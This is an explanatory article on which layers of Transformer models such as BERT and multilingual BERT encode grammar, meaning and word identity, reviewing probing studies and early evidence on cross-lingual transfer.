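# What the Layers of Transformers Encode, and the "First Align, Then Predict" Pattern in Multilingual Models

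## Layers, pre-training and transfer between languages

A Transformer is a neural network that computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each element of a sequence, such as a sentence or a speech recording. It has a stack of layers, each of which revises the vectors from the layer below. Nearly all of today's large language models are Transformers, and so are many speech models. Developers usually train such a model first on a large amount of unlabelled text or audio, then on a particular task.

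Training adjusts all the layers of a transformer together towards a single objective at the output, without assigning each layer a role. Researchers have therefore had to find out afterwards which layers hold information about grammar, meaning or the sounds of speech. They have also tried to explain how multilingual models transfer what they learn between languages. Labelled examples are plentiful in English and scarce in most other languages, but a multilingual model that has learned a task from English examples can often do it in another language too. In *First Align, then Predict*, Muller, Elazar and colleagues (2021) attribute this to the lower layers aligning the languages and the upper layers doing the task.

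### One sentence through the stack

BERT, a text model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues introduced at Google in *BERT* (2018), first splits a sentence such as "The black dog sleeps" into tokens, which are common words or pieces of less common ones. English BERT has a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. An embedding table stores a vector for each token, learned in training, with 768 numbers in the smaller of BERT's two sizes. BERT adds a second vector for the token's position, because the layers above can't otherwise detect word order, and a third that marks whether the token belongs to the first or second of two input sentences. The result is Layer 0, where "dog" has the same vector in every sentence in which it occupies the same position.

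Twelve Transformer layers follow Layer 0, numbered 1 to 12 from input to output. Each layer has two parts. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the original Transformer design for machine translation.

The first part, self-attention, moves information between tokens. The layer computes a query from the vector for "dog", and a key and a value from the vector of every token in the sentence, including "dog". Queries, keys and values are shorter vectors than the ones they are computed from. The dot product of the query with each key, divided by the square root of their length, gives one score per token. A softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the output for "dog" is the weighted average of the values. Each BERT layer runs 12 such attention heads in parallel, each producing 64 numbers per token, and joins their outputs.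 The vector for "dog" can then include information from "black" and "sleeps". The second part is a small feed-forward network that processes each token separately, widening its vector to 3,072 numbers and then reducing it back to 768.

Neither part throws away what came in. Each adds its output to its input, and a normalisation step rescales the sum. Wu and Dredze (2019), in *Beto, Bentz, Becas*, write the whole layer out in formulas, which come to the following if one leaves out dropout (the random zeroing of numbers during training):

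a = norm(h + attention(h))

h′ = norm(a + feedforward(a))

Here h stands for the layer's input vectors and h′ for its output vectors. A token's hidden state at a layer is the vector the layer outputs for that token.

Because each layer adds its output to its input, information that enters low in the stack can persist through many layers. This makes it harder to say what a layer "encodes", since a property found in the hidden states of Layer 9 may well come from Layer 3. Comparing layers is easier, because hidden states have 768 numbers at every layer and researchers can apply the same tool to each.

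An output layer sits on top of the stack. In a language model, it maps a hidden state to one score per vocabulary entry, and a softmax turns those scores into probabilities.

### Pre-training and fine-tuning

The first and longest phase of training is self-supervised, which means that the correct answers come from the data and no person has to label them. BERT's main exercise is to fill gaps. The procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random, replaces 80% of these with a mask symbol, swaps 10% for a random token and leaves 10% unchanged. The model must then predict the original token in each of those places. Devlin and colleagues did not mask every chosen token because the mask symbol never occurs in later use, and they did not want a model that worked only when it was present. Since the gap can be anywhere, BERT's attention runs in both directions, so the hidden state for "dog" depends on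 the words after it as well as those before. BERT was also trained to tell whether one sentence followed another in the source text or came from elsewhere.

Generative models, the family behind today's chatbots, are trained to predict the next token. Each position can therefore attend only to itself and earlier positions, since otherwise the model could see the token it has to predict. To enforce this, each attention layer sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives them a weight of zero. The training task also affects what the upper layers have to encode. In a generative model, the last hidden state at "dog" is used to predict the next word, perhaps "sleeps", whereas BERT's last hidden state at a masked position is used to predict the word at that position. A finding about the upper layers of one family may therefore not hold for the other.

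Speech needs a further change because it has no ready-made vocabulary. The signal is continuous, has thousands of measurements per second and has no marked boundaries between its units (Mohamed, Lee and colleagues, 2022, *Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning*). In *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020), a convolutional encoder slides small filters along the raw waveform to turn the audio into one vector about every 20 milliseconds. These vectors, or frames, serve as tokens, and in speech models they count as Layer 0. The procedure then masks spans of frames, about 300 milliseconds long on average, until roughly half the recording is hidden. A stack of 12 or 24 Transformer layers processes the result.

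Audio has no ready-made set of words to predict in the masked frames, so wav2vec 2.0 learns its own inventory of sound units while it trains. It has two codebooks with 320 entries each and describes a frame by one entry from each, which allows 102,400 combinations. For every masked frame, the model must identify the true unit among 100 distractors from other masked parts of the same recording. Training pushes the hidden state towards a high cosine similarity (a small angle) to the true unit and a low one to the distractors. A second term in the loss pushes the model to use all the codebook entries about equally often.

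After pre-training, the developer fine-tunes the model on labelled examples. This means replacing the output layer with a new one that has random weights, then training on the task, normally updating all the pre-trained weights as well. The new layer is small. A part-of-speech tagger, which labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on, needs one linear map from 768 numbers to the set of tags. With 17 tags, that adds about 13,000 weights to a model with 110 million. Alternatively, the developer can freeze the pre-trained model and use its hidden states as input to a separate classifier. The two approaches can also be combined. When Baevski and colleagues fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 to transcribe speech, they trained only the new output layer for the first 10,000 updates, then trained the Transformer layers too, and kept the convolutional encoder frozen throughout.

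### One model, 104 languages

Google trained multilingual BERT, or mBERT, on the combined Wikipedia text of 104 languages, using the same training tasks as for BERT. Because the English Wikipedia is much larger than most others, Google sampled large languages less than their size would suggest and small ones more. All languages share one vocabulary, which has about 120,000 tokens according to Wu and Dredze and 110,000 according to the model card, Hugging Face's *BERT multilingual base model (cased)*.

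mBERT has 179 million parameters, compared with 110 million for English BERT. Practically all of the difference comes from mBERT's larger vocabulary, which has 90,000 extra entries of 768 numbers each, or about 69 million parameters. mBERT's 12 layers handle 104 languages but are the same size as the 12 layers English BERT uses for one.

Researchers became interested in mBERT because of zero-shot cross-lingual transfer. Suppose someone wants a part-of-speech tagger for French but has labelled sentences only in English. Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, tested this kind of transfer by putting a tagging layer on top of mBERT's last layer and fine-tuning the whole model on labelled sentences in one language. In English, "The black dog sleeps" would be labelled determiner, adjective, noun, verb. If the tokeniser split a word, the tag for its first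 piece counted for the whole word. They then gave the same model sentences in another language and counted the correct tags. In a French sentence such as "Le chien noir dort", the adjective follows the noun, so a model that had only memorised the English order of tags would get it wrong.

"Zero-shot" means that the model is trained without labelled examples in the target language. mBERT was pre-trained on the French Wikipedia, but it was given no tagged French sentences and no information about which French words or sentences correspond to which English ones. To avoid using any French labels, Wu and Dredze used English data even to choose settings such as the learning rate.

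There are good reasons to expect this transfer to fail. mBERT's input doesn't identify the language, and its training goal doesn't require "dog" and "chien" to have similar vectors. Filling a gap in a French sentence takes French vocabulary and grammar, and it is hard to see how English would help. mBERT might therefore have become 104 separate language models, each with its own region of the 768-dimensional space, and Wu and Dredze ask whether it did. In that case the tagging layer, whose weights come from English alone, would receive French vectors unlike anything in its training and do little better than guess. Some tokens, such as numbers, web addresses and "DNA", occur in many languages, but "dog" and "chien" have no letters in common.

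Fine-tuning is another reason for doubt, because it updates the weights of all 12 layers using only English examples. Even if pre-training had somehow aligned the model's representations of French and English, nothing in the fine-tuning objective would keep them aligned.

### The older method in two steps

Before mBERT, researchers set up transfer between languages by hand. They first made a representation that the languages shared, then trained a task model on it in the language that had labels. Muller and colleagues describe mBERT with this pipeline in mind.

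*A Survey of Cross-lingual Word Embedding Models* (Ruder, Vulić and Søgaard, 2017) describes several ways to take the first step. An early one was to drop the words altogether. A parser works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, and a "delexicalised" parser does this using only labels such as determiner, noun, adjective and verb, which mean much the same in French as in English. This doesn't help the tagger in the example, because those labels are what it is supposed to find.

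The more popular way was to line up word vectors. Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, trained a separate set of vectors for each language, with one fixed vector per word, from the company that words keep in ordinary text. They then noticed that when they plotted the English numbers from "one" to "five" and the Spanish ones from "uno" to "cinco", the two sets of points formed similar patterns, apart from a rotation and a change of scale. Their explanation was that languages share concepts because people everywhere talk about the same world. If that holds for the vocabulary at large, a single matrix W should carry one language's space onto the other's. To find it they took the 5,000 most frequent words of the source language with their translations, and chose W to make the following sum as small as possible:

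Σ ‖W xᵢ − zᵢ‖²

Here xᵢ is the vector of the i-th source word and zᵢ is the vector of its translation. Once W is known, it can also be applied to words outside the dictionary, by multiplying a new word's vector by W and finding the result's nearest neighbours among the target-language vectors. Many later versions restricted W to rotations and reflections, which preserve the distances between words within a language. To join more than two languages, researchers mapped the others into the space of one pivot language, usually English. Ruder and colleagues describe a case with 89 languages besides English and a dictionary for each.

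The second step is routine. Researchers train the tagger on English sentences, with English word vectors as input, then map the French vectors into the English space and run the tagger on French. How well it works on French depends on the map, and Ruder and colleagues doubt that a single linear map can adequately capture the differences between two languages.

mBERT differs from the older pipeline in that its training has no step meant to align the languages. Muller and colleagues say the older pipeline required explicit supervision, which is slightly too simple. By 2018, some methods already worked without bilingual data, either by using identically spelled words as a makeshift dictionary or by matching the two languages' vectors with no dictionary at all, though they still needed a deliberate alignment step.

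### Three kinds of evidence

In the older pipeline, people built the shared representation and the task model separately, so the border between them is clear. If mBERT has such a border, it lies somewhere among 12 identically designed layers, and researchers have to find it indirectly.

Researchers have mostly used probes to study what layers encode. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as part of speech, from the frozen hidden states of one layer. High accuracy shows that the hidden states contain information about the property, but Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers* that it does not show that the model uses this information.

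Similarity measures do not require a trained classifier. Researchers run sentences and their translations through the model and compare the two sets of hidden states at each layer, often with a score between 0 and 1. The score can show which layers represent two languages similarly, but not whether any task depends on that similarity.

In an intervention, researchers change the model and measure the effect on its performance. For instance, they can give a layer random weights before fine-tuning (re-initialisation) or hold its pre-trained weights fixed while the rest of the model trains (freezing). If French accuracy falls after re-initialisation, that is direct evidence that transfer relied on what the layer had learned in pre-training. It is harder to interpret a result in which accuracy does not fall, because the re-initialised layer, or the layers around it, may have learned the same function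 during fine-tuning.

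## 2019 to 2022: which layers of English BERT hold grammar and meaning

Many older programs for analysing text worked in stages. A part-of-speech tagger came first, and a parser then worked from its tags. Later stages used the parser's output to find out who did what to whom, and which expressions referred to the same thing. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, reported that information for these tasks appears in BERT's layers in roughly the same order, although nobody had designed BERT to work in stages. (NLP stands for natural language processing.)

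The claim spread quickly, usually in a shorter form that put surface features in the lower layers, grammar in the middle and meaning at the top. Muller and colleagues later described mBERT's layers as also having different functions at different depths, so it matters whether the claim about English BERT is well supported. The 2019 evidence is less tidy than the short version suggests, because its two measures of depth place part-of-speech tagging eight layers apart in the same model.

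### One format for eight tasks

Linguistic tasks have different kinds of output. Tagging gives one label per word, parsing gives a tree, and coreference gives groups of expressions that refer to the same thing. To compare these tasks, Tenney and colleagues used edge probing, which breaks each task into small predictions of the right label for one or two given stretches of a sentence. The table shows examples from "The black dog sleeps because it is tired", with other words where that sentence has no suitable example.

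| Task | Words given to the probe | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | "dog" | noun |
| Constituents | "The black dog" | noun phrase |
| Dependencies | "dog", "sleeps" | subject |
| Entities | "Toronto" | place |
| Semantic roles | "sleeps", "The black dog" | the one who sleeps |
| Coreference | "The black dog", "it" | same referent |
| Semantic proto-roles | "sleeps", "The black dog" | properties of the participant, such as being alive |
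| Relations | "burn", "stove" (in "a burn from the stove") | effect and cause |

The probe receives only the hidden states of the tokens in the given words. To label the link between "dog" and "sleeps", it receives the vectors for those words but not for "black" or "because". Any information it uses about the rest of the sentence must already be in those vectors, where self-attention put it. A learned weighted average turns each group of given words into a single vector, and a small neural network maps the one or two vectors to a label. BERT stays frozen, so the scores describe the pre-trained model before fine-tuning. All eight tasks are scored with F1, which combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the probe found.

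### Two measures of depth

One way to place a task is to let the probe read every layer and see which ones it comes to rely on. For each token, the probe's input is then a weighted sum of that token's hidden states:

h = γ (s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + … + s_L h_L)

L is the number of Transformer layers and γ a learned scale factor. The mixing weights s₀ to s_L come out of a softmax, so they are positive and add up to one. Training sets them along with the rest of the probe, separately for each task. The centre of gravity is the average layer number under these weights:

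centre of gravity = 0·s₀ + 1·s₁ + 2·s₂ + … + L·s_L

In a model with four Transformer layers, weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 on Layers 0 to 4 give a centre of gravity of 2, and so do five equal weights of 0.2. A task that isn't concentrated in any layer can therefore get the same value as one that peaks in the middle.

The mixing weights also don't reveal how early in the stack a label becomes predictable. For that, Tenney and colleagues trained a series of probes for each task. Probe 0 can read only Layer 0, where the vector for a word contains nothing about its neighbours. Probe 1 can read Layers 0 and 1, Probe 2 can read Layers 0 to 2, and so on to the top. The gain at a layer is the improvement that comes from adding it:

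Δ_ℓ = score(P_ℓ) − score(P_ℓ₋₁)

The expected layer is the average layer number, this time weighted by the gains:

expected layer = (1·Δ₁ + 2·Δ₂ + … + L·Δ_L) / (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_L)

Here is an invented example with four Transformer layers.

| Layers the probe can read | F1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | – |
| 0–1 | 80 | 10 |
| 0–2 | 84 | 4 |
| 0–3 | 89 | 5 |
| 0–4 | 90 | 1 |

The expected layer is (1×10 + 2×4 + 3×5 + 4×1) / (10 + 4 + 5 + 1) = 37/20 = 1.85. This calculation leaves out the 70 points that the probe scores from Layer 0 alone, so it measures only what context adds. If each of the four layers had instead added 5 points, the expected layer would be 2.5. A task that improves evenly across the layers therefore gets a later expected layer than the task in the table, even though its gains aren't concentrated in any layer.

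### The order in BERT-large

These are the results for BERT-large, the bigger of BERT's two sizes, with 24 Transformer layers.

| Task | Expected layer | Centre of gravity |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 3.39 | 11.68 |
| Constituents | 3.79 | 13.06 |
| Entities | 4.64 | 13.16 |
| Dependencies | 5.69 | 13.75 |
| Semantic roles | 6.54 | 13.63 |
| Relations | 9.40 | 12.83 |
| Coreference | 9.47 | 15.80 |
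| Semantic proto-roles | 9.93 | 12.72 |

The expected layers follow the order that gave the paper its title: parts of speech, constituents, dependencies, semantic roles, coreference. The 12-layer BERT-base showed the same general order. In the 24-layer model, the centres of gravity nearly follow this order too, except that dependencies and semantic roles swap places by about a tenth of a layer. But seven of the eight tasks lie within about two layers of each other on that measure.

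The two columns differ widely because they measure different things. For many tasks the gains were largest in Layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights concentrated in Layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to easy examples. A probe can often guess from the words alone that "dog" is the subject of "sleeps", and a little context settles many of the remaining cases. The hard cases need more layers. The largest mixing weights tend to fall on or just after the last layers that still improve the score. This makes sense if upper layers retain most of the information from lower ones, because a probe with access to every layer then does best by drawing on a depth that works for both easy and hard examples. Part-of-speech information is therefore at Layer 3 if we look for the point where most of the gain from context has appeared, and around Layer 12 if we look for where an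 unrestricted probe reads it.

The tasks closest to meaning are the hardest to assign to particular layers. For relations and proto-roles, the mixing weights were close to uniform, and the score kept improving across nearly all layers. Their centres of gravity were 12.83 and 12.72, close to the 12 that perfectly uniform weights over Layers 0 to 24 would give. For entities, Layer 1 was enough for many examples, but smaller improvements continued over many later layers. The paper leaves open whether BERT represents such things poorly or whether information about meaning is inherently harder to localise. In these results, much of the information about meaning is spread across all the layers rather than concentrated at the top, while grammatical information is easier to localise.

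Individual sentences don't always follow the average order. In one example, a baseball player "smoked" Toronto in the playoffs. Probes that read only the lower layers label "Toronto" as a place. Once the semantic-role probe has enough layers to label Toronto as the target of the verb, the entity label changes to an organisation, meaning the team. In a strict pipeline, early results would not change later. Tenney and colleagues interpret the change as BERT revising a low-level decision using later information. That is plausible, but the labels come from separately trained probes, and the order of the two changes doesn't establish that one caused the other. They also looked specifically for ambiguous sentences, because most labels change little across layers. About 89% of part-of-speech tags, for example, are already right at Layer 0.

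### The distance between words

The eight tasks differ in both linguistic level and how far apart the relevant words can be. A part-of-speech tag belongs to one word, whereas a pronoun may refer back to something twenty words earlier. If BERT needs more layers to connect distant words, coreference will appear in later layers whether or not it depends on meaning.

Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, tested this on BERT-base with the seven tasks other than part-of-speech tagging. They defined an example's context length as the distance between the first and last tokens that the label depends on. The distance from "dog" to "sleeps" is one in "The black dog sleeps" and eight in "The dog that the children chased around the garden sleeps", though the grammatical relation is the same. They computed the expected layer using only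 examples with context lengths below a limit, and raised the limit step by step. For coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relations, the expected layer rose as the limit increased.

An average over a whole dataset therefore depends on how many long examples the dataset happens to contain, and it can reverse an order that holds at every length. Suppose two tasks have these expected layers:

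| | Short examples | Long examples | Share of long examples | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 2 | 6 | 80% | 5.2 |
| Entities | 3 | 7 | 10% | 3.4 |

Dependencies come one layer earlier than entities in both the short and the long examples. But the average layer is 0.2×2 + 0.8×6 = 5.2 for dependencies and 0.9×3 + 0.1×7 = 3.4 for entities, so dependencies appear to come almost two layers later, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. These plain averages assume that short and long examples bring the same total gain. Otherwise the group with the larger gain counts for more.

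Slobodkin and colleagues found a real case of this in the same two tasks. They sorted the examples into four ranges of length, and in each range dependencies had a lower expected layer than entities. The order flips if the dependencies come only from the range of nine or more tokens and the entities only from the range of three to five. Entities also come before dependencies in the BERT-large results above, whereas the 2019 abstract lists parsing before entities. For this pair, then, controlling for length brings BERT-base closer to the order in the abstract.

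Choosing the mix of lengths separately for each task can produce 196 different rankings of the seven tasks. There are 5,040 possible rankings, so about 96% of them can't be produced by any choice of examples. One of the 196 runs from constituents through dependencies, semantic roles, relations, entities and coreference to proto-roles, which is fairly close to the 2019 order. The datasets required are also too extreme for anyone to assemble by accident.

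A more realistic comparison gives one task the other's actual distribution of lengths. Even then, the gap between two tasks could grow to more than 50 times its original size (a change of 1.24 layers) or shrink by 86%, and some pairs of tasks switched order. Slobodkin and his co-authors reproduced the 2019 measurements, so those still hold, but a higher expected layer doesn't show that BERT performs a task later because of the kind of task it is. They propose comparing tasks separately within each range of lengths.

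### Whether the pipeline exists

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, object to the expected layer as a measure of depth. They numbered the eight tasks of 2019 in pipeline order and correlated this order with each measure of depth. The correlation is 0.933 for the expected layer but 0.319 for the centre of gravity, which could easily be chance with only eight tasks. They also calculated how unevenly each task's gains fall across the layers, regardless of which layers they are. This unevenness correlates with pipeline order almost as strongly as the expected layer does, at −0.869, so the gains of later tasks tend to spread more evenly.

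Evenly spread gains push the expected layer towards the middle of the stack, as in the invented four-layer example. In BERT-large that would be 12.5, higher than any expected layer in the table. Semantic tasks would therefore have much the same expected layers whether they were solved late or throughout the stack. In the 2019 data, the largest single gain falls within the first four layers for every task, and at Layer 1 for six of the eight. Niu and colleagues conclude that the results fit the pipeline no better than they fit a model in which surface, grammatical and semantic information run in parallel through all the layers, with semantic information spread most evenly. They also call it a fallacy to average layer numbers, because these only give an order. That objection is weaker, since an average depth can be a useful summary as long as nobody takes the units too literally.

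A second set of probe results from 2019, for BERT-base, had seemed to support the same picture. It covers ten sentence-level tasks: two on surface features (sentence length and which words appear), three on grammar, and five that count as semantic, such as the tense of the main verb. The surface tasks peak at Layers 3 and 4, the grammatical ones at 6, 7 and 9, and the semantic ones at 6, 7, 9, 9 and 12. Niu and his co-authors measured how closely the peaks follow the order from surface to grammar to meaning, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of items and near 0 when they are unrelated. For all ten tasks τ is 0.596, but without the two surface tasks it drops to 0.269. Some of the peaks also mean little. For tense, no two layers from 6 to 11 differ by more than about 0.3 percentage points. Tense is also arguably part of grammar, as the paper acknowledges in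 a footnote.

They then built a probe called GridLoc, which learns one set of weights over the tokens at each layer and another over the layers, with weights that can differ for each sentence. They trained it with 20 random seeds per task. Surface tasks again relied on lower layers, but grammatical and semantic tasks were hard to tell apart by depth (τ = 0.134). The preferred layer also varied between sentences. On the task of detecting two swapped words, its standard deviation was 2.16 layers with one random seed and 0.78 with another.

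The probe was far more consistent in which words it relied on than in which layers. The probe for tense put its weight on the verb or the verb's ending at nearly every depth. The exception was a task about the depth of the sentence's parse tree, where prepositions mattered most around Layer 3 and nouns around Layer 7. Both are parts of speech, so here information from the same stage of the pipeline sits at different depths. Researchers dispute whether attention weights explain what a model relies on, so how much these weights reveal about BERT is debatable. Still, the old data and the new probe both separated surface features from everything else, without showing a border between grammar and meaning.

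### What a probe's score leaves open

All of these comparisons assume that a probe's score reflects something in BERT, but the probe might instead learn the task from its own training examples. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed checking for this with control tasks, which assign each word a fixed, arbitrary label. For example, "dog" might always be label 7 and "sleeps" always label 31. No model can have encoded these labels in pre-training, because they were invented afterwards, so a probe can only learn them by memorising which label goes with each word.

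Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose one probe gets 97% on parts of speech and 92% on the control, and another gets 96% and 70%. The first has a selectivity of 5 points and the second has 26, so the second probe's result is better evidence about the hidden states, despite its slightly lower accuracy.

Hewitt and Liang compared layers in ELMo, an older language model with recurrent layers instead of Transformer layers. Part-of-speech probes were slightly more accurate on its first layer than on its second, but substantially more selective on the second. A likely reason is that lower layers preserve the word's identity more plainly, which makes memorising easier. An early peak in accuracy may therefore be partly due to the probe as well as the model.

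Even a selective probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar et al., 2021) introduced a method that tests for use by removing a property, such as part of speech, from the hidden states. Elazar and colleagues train a linear classifier to read the property, then remove the directions it relied on from every hidden state. They repeat this until no linear classifier can recover the property, then pass what remains to BERT's output layer and measure how much worse it predicts words. For comparison, they remove the same number of random directions, because any deletion may do some damage. They found that how easily a probe could read a property did not predict how much removing it worsened word prediction.

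*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) compared 32 open models, including larger and newer ones than BERT. It found that how well probes extract syntactic structure from a model does not predict how well the model does on targeted tests of English syntax. In these models, as in BERT, grammatical behaviour therefore does not necessarily depend on the layers where grammar is easy to read.

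### Why the last layers turn back to the word

Only one of the ten tasks tested on BERT-base does best at Layer 12, the last layer. If each layer built steadily on the one below, from letters to meaning, more tasks should peak there. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2019) offers an explanation based on the purpose of BERT's last layer.

They trained Transformers of the same design on different objectives, including predicting the next token and filling masked gaps as BERT does. They then estimated the mutual information between a token's hidden state and the identity of the input token, which measures how much information about the input token remains in the vector at a given layer. In the model that predicts the next token, this information declines from layer to layer, as the vector at "dog" comes to represent what may follow "dog".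 In the masked model, it declines at first and then rises again near the top.

Voita and her co-authors describe this as two phases. During context encoding, the hidden state takes in information from the surrounding words and loses some of its own token's identity. The vector for "dog" becomes less about that particular word and more about something like "animal, subject of this sentence". During token reconstruction, the upper layers recover the specific token. The training objective requires this because the output layer must predict the token at that position, which takes details that separate "dog" from "hound". BERT's training procedure leaves some of the chosen tokens unchanged, and for those the correct prediction is the input token itself.

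On this account, probe scores fall in the top layers because those layers prepare the output for the pre-training task, not because they are worse at language. The model builds a more general representation of each word in its context as a step towards that output. In speech models trained on masked audio, the upper layers' representations similarly become more like the input again.

### The order in current models

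Most of this work studied models that were small even for 2022. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, ran the same probes on 25 models, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and in six languages. They probed for a word's dictionary form, which "walk" and "walked" share, and its inflection, which "walked" and "jumped" share.

In English, linear probes recovered a word's dictionary form with 80 to 100% accuracy in the first layers, but accuracy fell in later layers. The steepest fall in English was from 90% to 30%, in DeBERTa-v3-large, a text encoder with 24 layers. Accuracy fell less for probes with a hidden layer, so some of the information remains in a form that a linear probe can't recover. Accuracy for inflection, which is part of grammar, stayed at 90 to 100% in every layer, with no peak in the middle. This may be partly because inflection is often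 visible in the word itself, as in the ending "-ed". When a tokeniser split a word, Li and Subramani also used the vector of its last piece, where such endings appear in English.

They report that information about the dictionary form fades in all architectures, including BERT, which fits poorly with a reconstruction phase near the top. The tests differ slightly, since a linear probe for the dictionary form measures something narrower than mutual information with the input token. But the rise that Voita's team saw evidently doesn't appear in every measure of word identity.

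*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) is the most direct test of grammar against meaning in a large generative model. The researchers tested DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters and 61 layers, on about 2,000 English sentences. Each sentence had a "twin" with the same sequence of parts of speech but an unrelated meaning, and a paraphrase with the same meaning in different words. For example, the twin of "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" was "A clever fox hid behind a bush".

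To compare the originals with their twins at a given layer, they find each original's nearest neighbour among the other originals and check whether the corresponding twins are also near each other. They then do the same in the other direction and rescale the result so that 1 means the nearest neighbours always match and 0 means the two sets are unrelated. They compare paraphrases in the same way. The method uses no trained classifier, so the result can't reflect something a probe learned by itself.

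When the hidden states of a sentence's last tokens were concatenated, similarity between twins was above 0.7 at every layer. Similarity between paraphrases started low, peaked in the central layers and dropped clearly only at the last layer. This partly supports the order found in 2019, since grammar appears before meaning. But grammar is already present before the middle layers, and meaning is strongest in the middle rather than at the top. Qwen2-7b and Gemma3-12b, two much smaller models, gave broadly similar results, though in Gemma the semantic phase came earlier and was followed by a dip.

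Acevedo and colleagues also tested whether the two kinds of information can be separated. They averaged the vectors of many sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech, so that the differing meanings roughly cancel out, and obtained a vector S for the shared structure. For meaning, they averaged the vectors of a sentence's translations into six other languages. To remove the structure from a sentence vector X, they subtracted the part of X that points in the direction of S:

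X − (X·S / |S|²) S

Removing the grammar vector cut the accuracy of a linear probe for the part-of-speech sequence from 85% to 10%. In a test that matches sentences with their paraphrases, the share of sentences with the right paraphrase among the top three candidates rose from 85% to 90%. Removing the meaning vector instead left the grammar probe at 85% and lowered the paraphrase score to 66%. The separation was less clean on the neighbour-based measure, because removing grammar also made paraphrases less alike, especially in the central layers.

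In this experiment, "grammar" means a sequence of parts of speech, which is a shallow definition. Acevedo and colleagues note that sentences with different structures can share the same sequence. For example, "She cut the bread with a knife" and "She read the book on the shelf" have the same sequence, but "with a knife" describes the cutting and "on the shelf" describes the book. Most part-of-speech tags were already readable from BERT's Layer 0, so it is not surprising that such sequences are easy to detect early in DeepSeek-V3. The experiment's sentences also have at most ten words, so it doesn't show whether grammatical links over longer distances would appear as early.

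## 2019 and 2020: the first tests for representations shared across languages

Probes on English BERT compare its layers. To explain how mBERT transfers a task from English to French, researchers also had to compare how the same layer represents different languages. Papers from 2019 and 2020 disagreed about whether these representations were shared across languages, largely because they measured similarity in different ways.

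### Transfer without shared words

The simplest explanation for transfer is that languages share tokens. A model that learns from English examples that "Paris" is a place can label "Paris" in a French sentence without knowing any French. Pires and colleagues tested this with named entities (people, places and organisations) in 16 languages. They fine-tuned on one language, tested on another, and measured how many entity tokens the two datasets shared. English BERT did worse as the overlap shrank, and its F1 was near zero between languages with different scripts. Overlap hardly mattered for mBERT, whose F1 was still between 40% and 70% for language pairs with almost no overlap.

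Part-of-speech tagging gave similar results. Hindi and Urdu are closely related but use different scripts. After fine-tuning on Urdu alone, mBERT tagged 91% of Hindi words correctly, against 97% after fine-tuning on Hindi. After fine-tuning on English, it tagged 87% of Bulgarian words correctly but only 49% of Japanese words. Pires and colleagues suspect that word order explains the gap, because English and Bulgarian put the verb between the subject and object, while Japanese puts it last. Their averages support this only in part. Transfer from subject-verb-object languages was 82% accurate to other subject-verb-object languages and 67% to verb-final ones, but transfer from verb-final languages was about 64% accurate to either type.

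Shared tokens might still matter during pre-training. Pires and colleagues suggested that numbers and web addresses pull the words around them into a common space. Karthikeyan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, tested this by replacing every character in the English Wikipedia with one that no other language uses. The resulting "Fake-English" has the grammar and statistics of English but shares no tokens with Spanish, Hindi or Russian. They pre-trained small bilingual models and fine-tuned them on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With Fake-English in place of English, accuracy fell from 72.3% to 70.9% on Spanish, from 60.1% to 59.6% on Hindi and from 66.4% to 65.7% on Russian.

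Accuracy dropped more when Karthikeyan and colleagues heavily shuffled the word order in both pre-training languages, falling from 59.6% to 43.1% on Hindi, where guessing would give about 33%. When they replaced the target-language text with random words drawn at their normal frequencies, accuracy fell to roughly the level of guessing for all three languages. The models evidently need training text that preserves which words occur together, and preferably their order.

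Conneau, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, removed the overlap more simply, by adding a language label to every vocabulary entry so that the English "DNA" and the French "DNA" became different tokens. Averaged over French, Russian and Chinese, scores fell by 1.1 points on inference, 2.4 on named entities and 0.9 on parsing. So shared tokens help transfer a little, but transfer doesn't depend on them.

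### Finding a translation by its vector

If mBERT represents meaning in the same way across languages, it should be possible to find a sentence's translation by looking for a nearby vector. Pires and colleagues tried this on mBERT without any fine-tuning, using 5,000 English sentences and their German translations. At each layer they did the following:

1. They averaged the hidden states of each sentence's tokens, leaving out BERT's special tokens, to get one vector per sentence.
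2. They subtracted each English vector from the vector of its German translation, and averaged these differences over all pairs.
3. They added this average difference to every English vector.
4. For each shifted English vector they took the closest German one, and counted how often it belonged to the correct translation.

The shift contains no information about which sentences are translations of each other, because the average of the differences equals the average German vector minus the average English one. Even so, the closest German sentence was the correct translation more than half the time at all but the bottom layers. A random guess among 5,000 sentences would be right one time in 5,000. The curves for English–Russian and Urdu–Hindi were similar.

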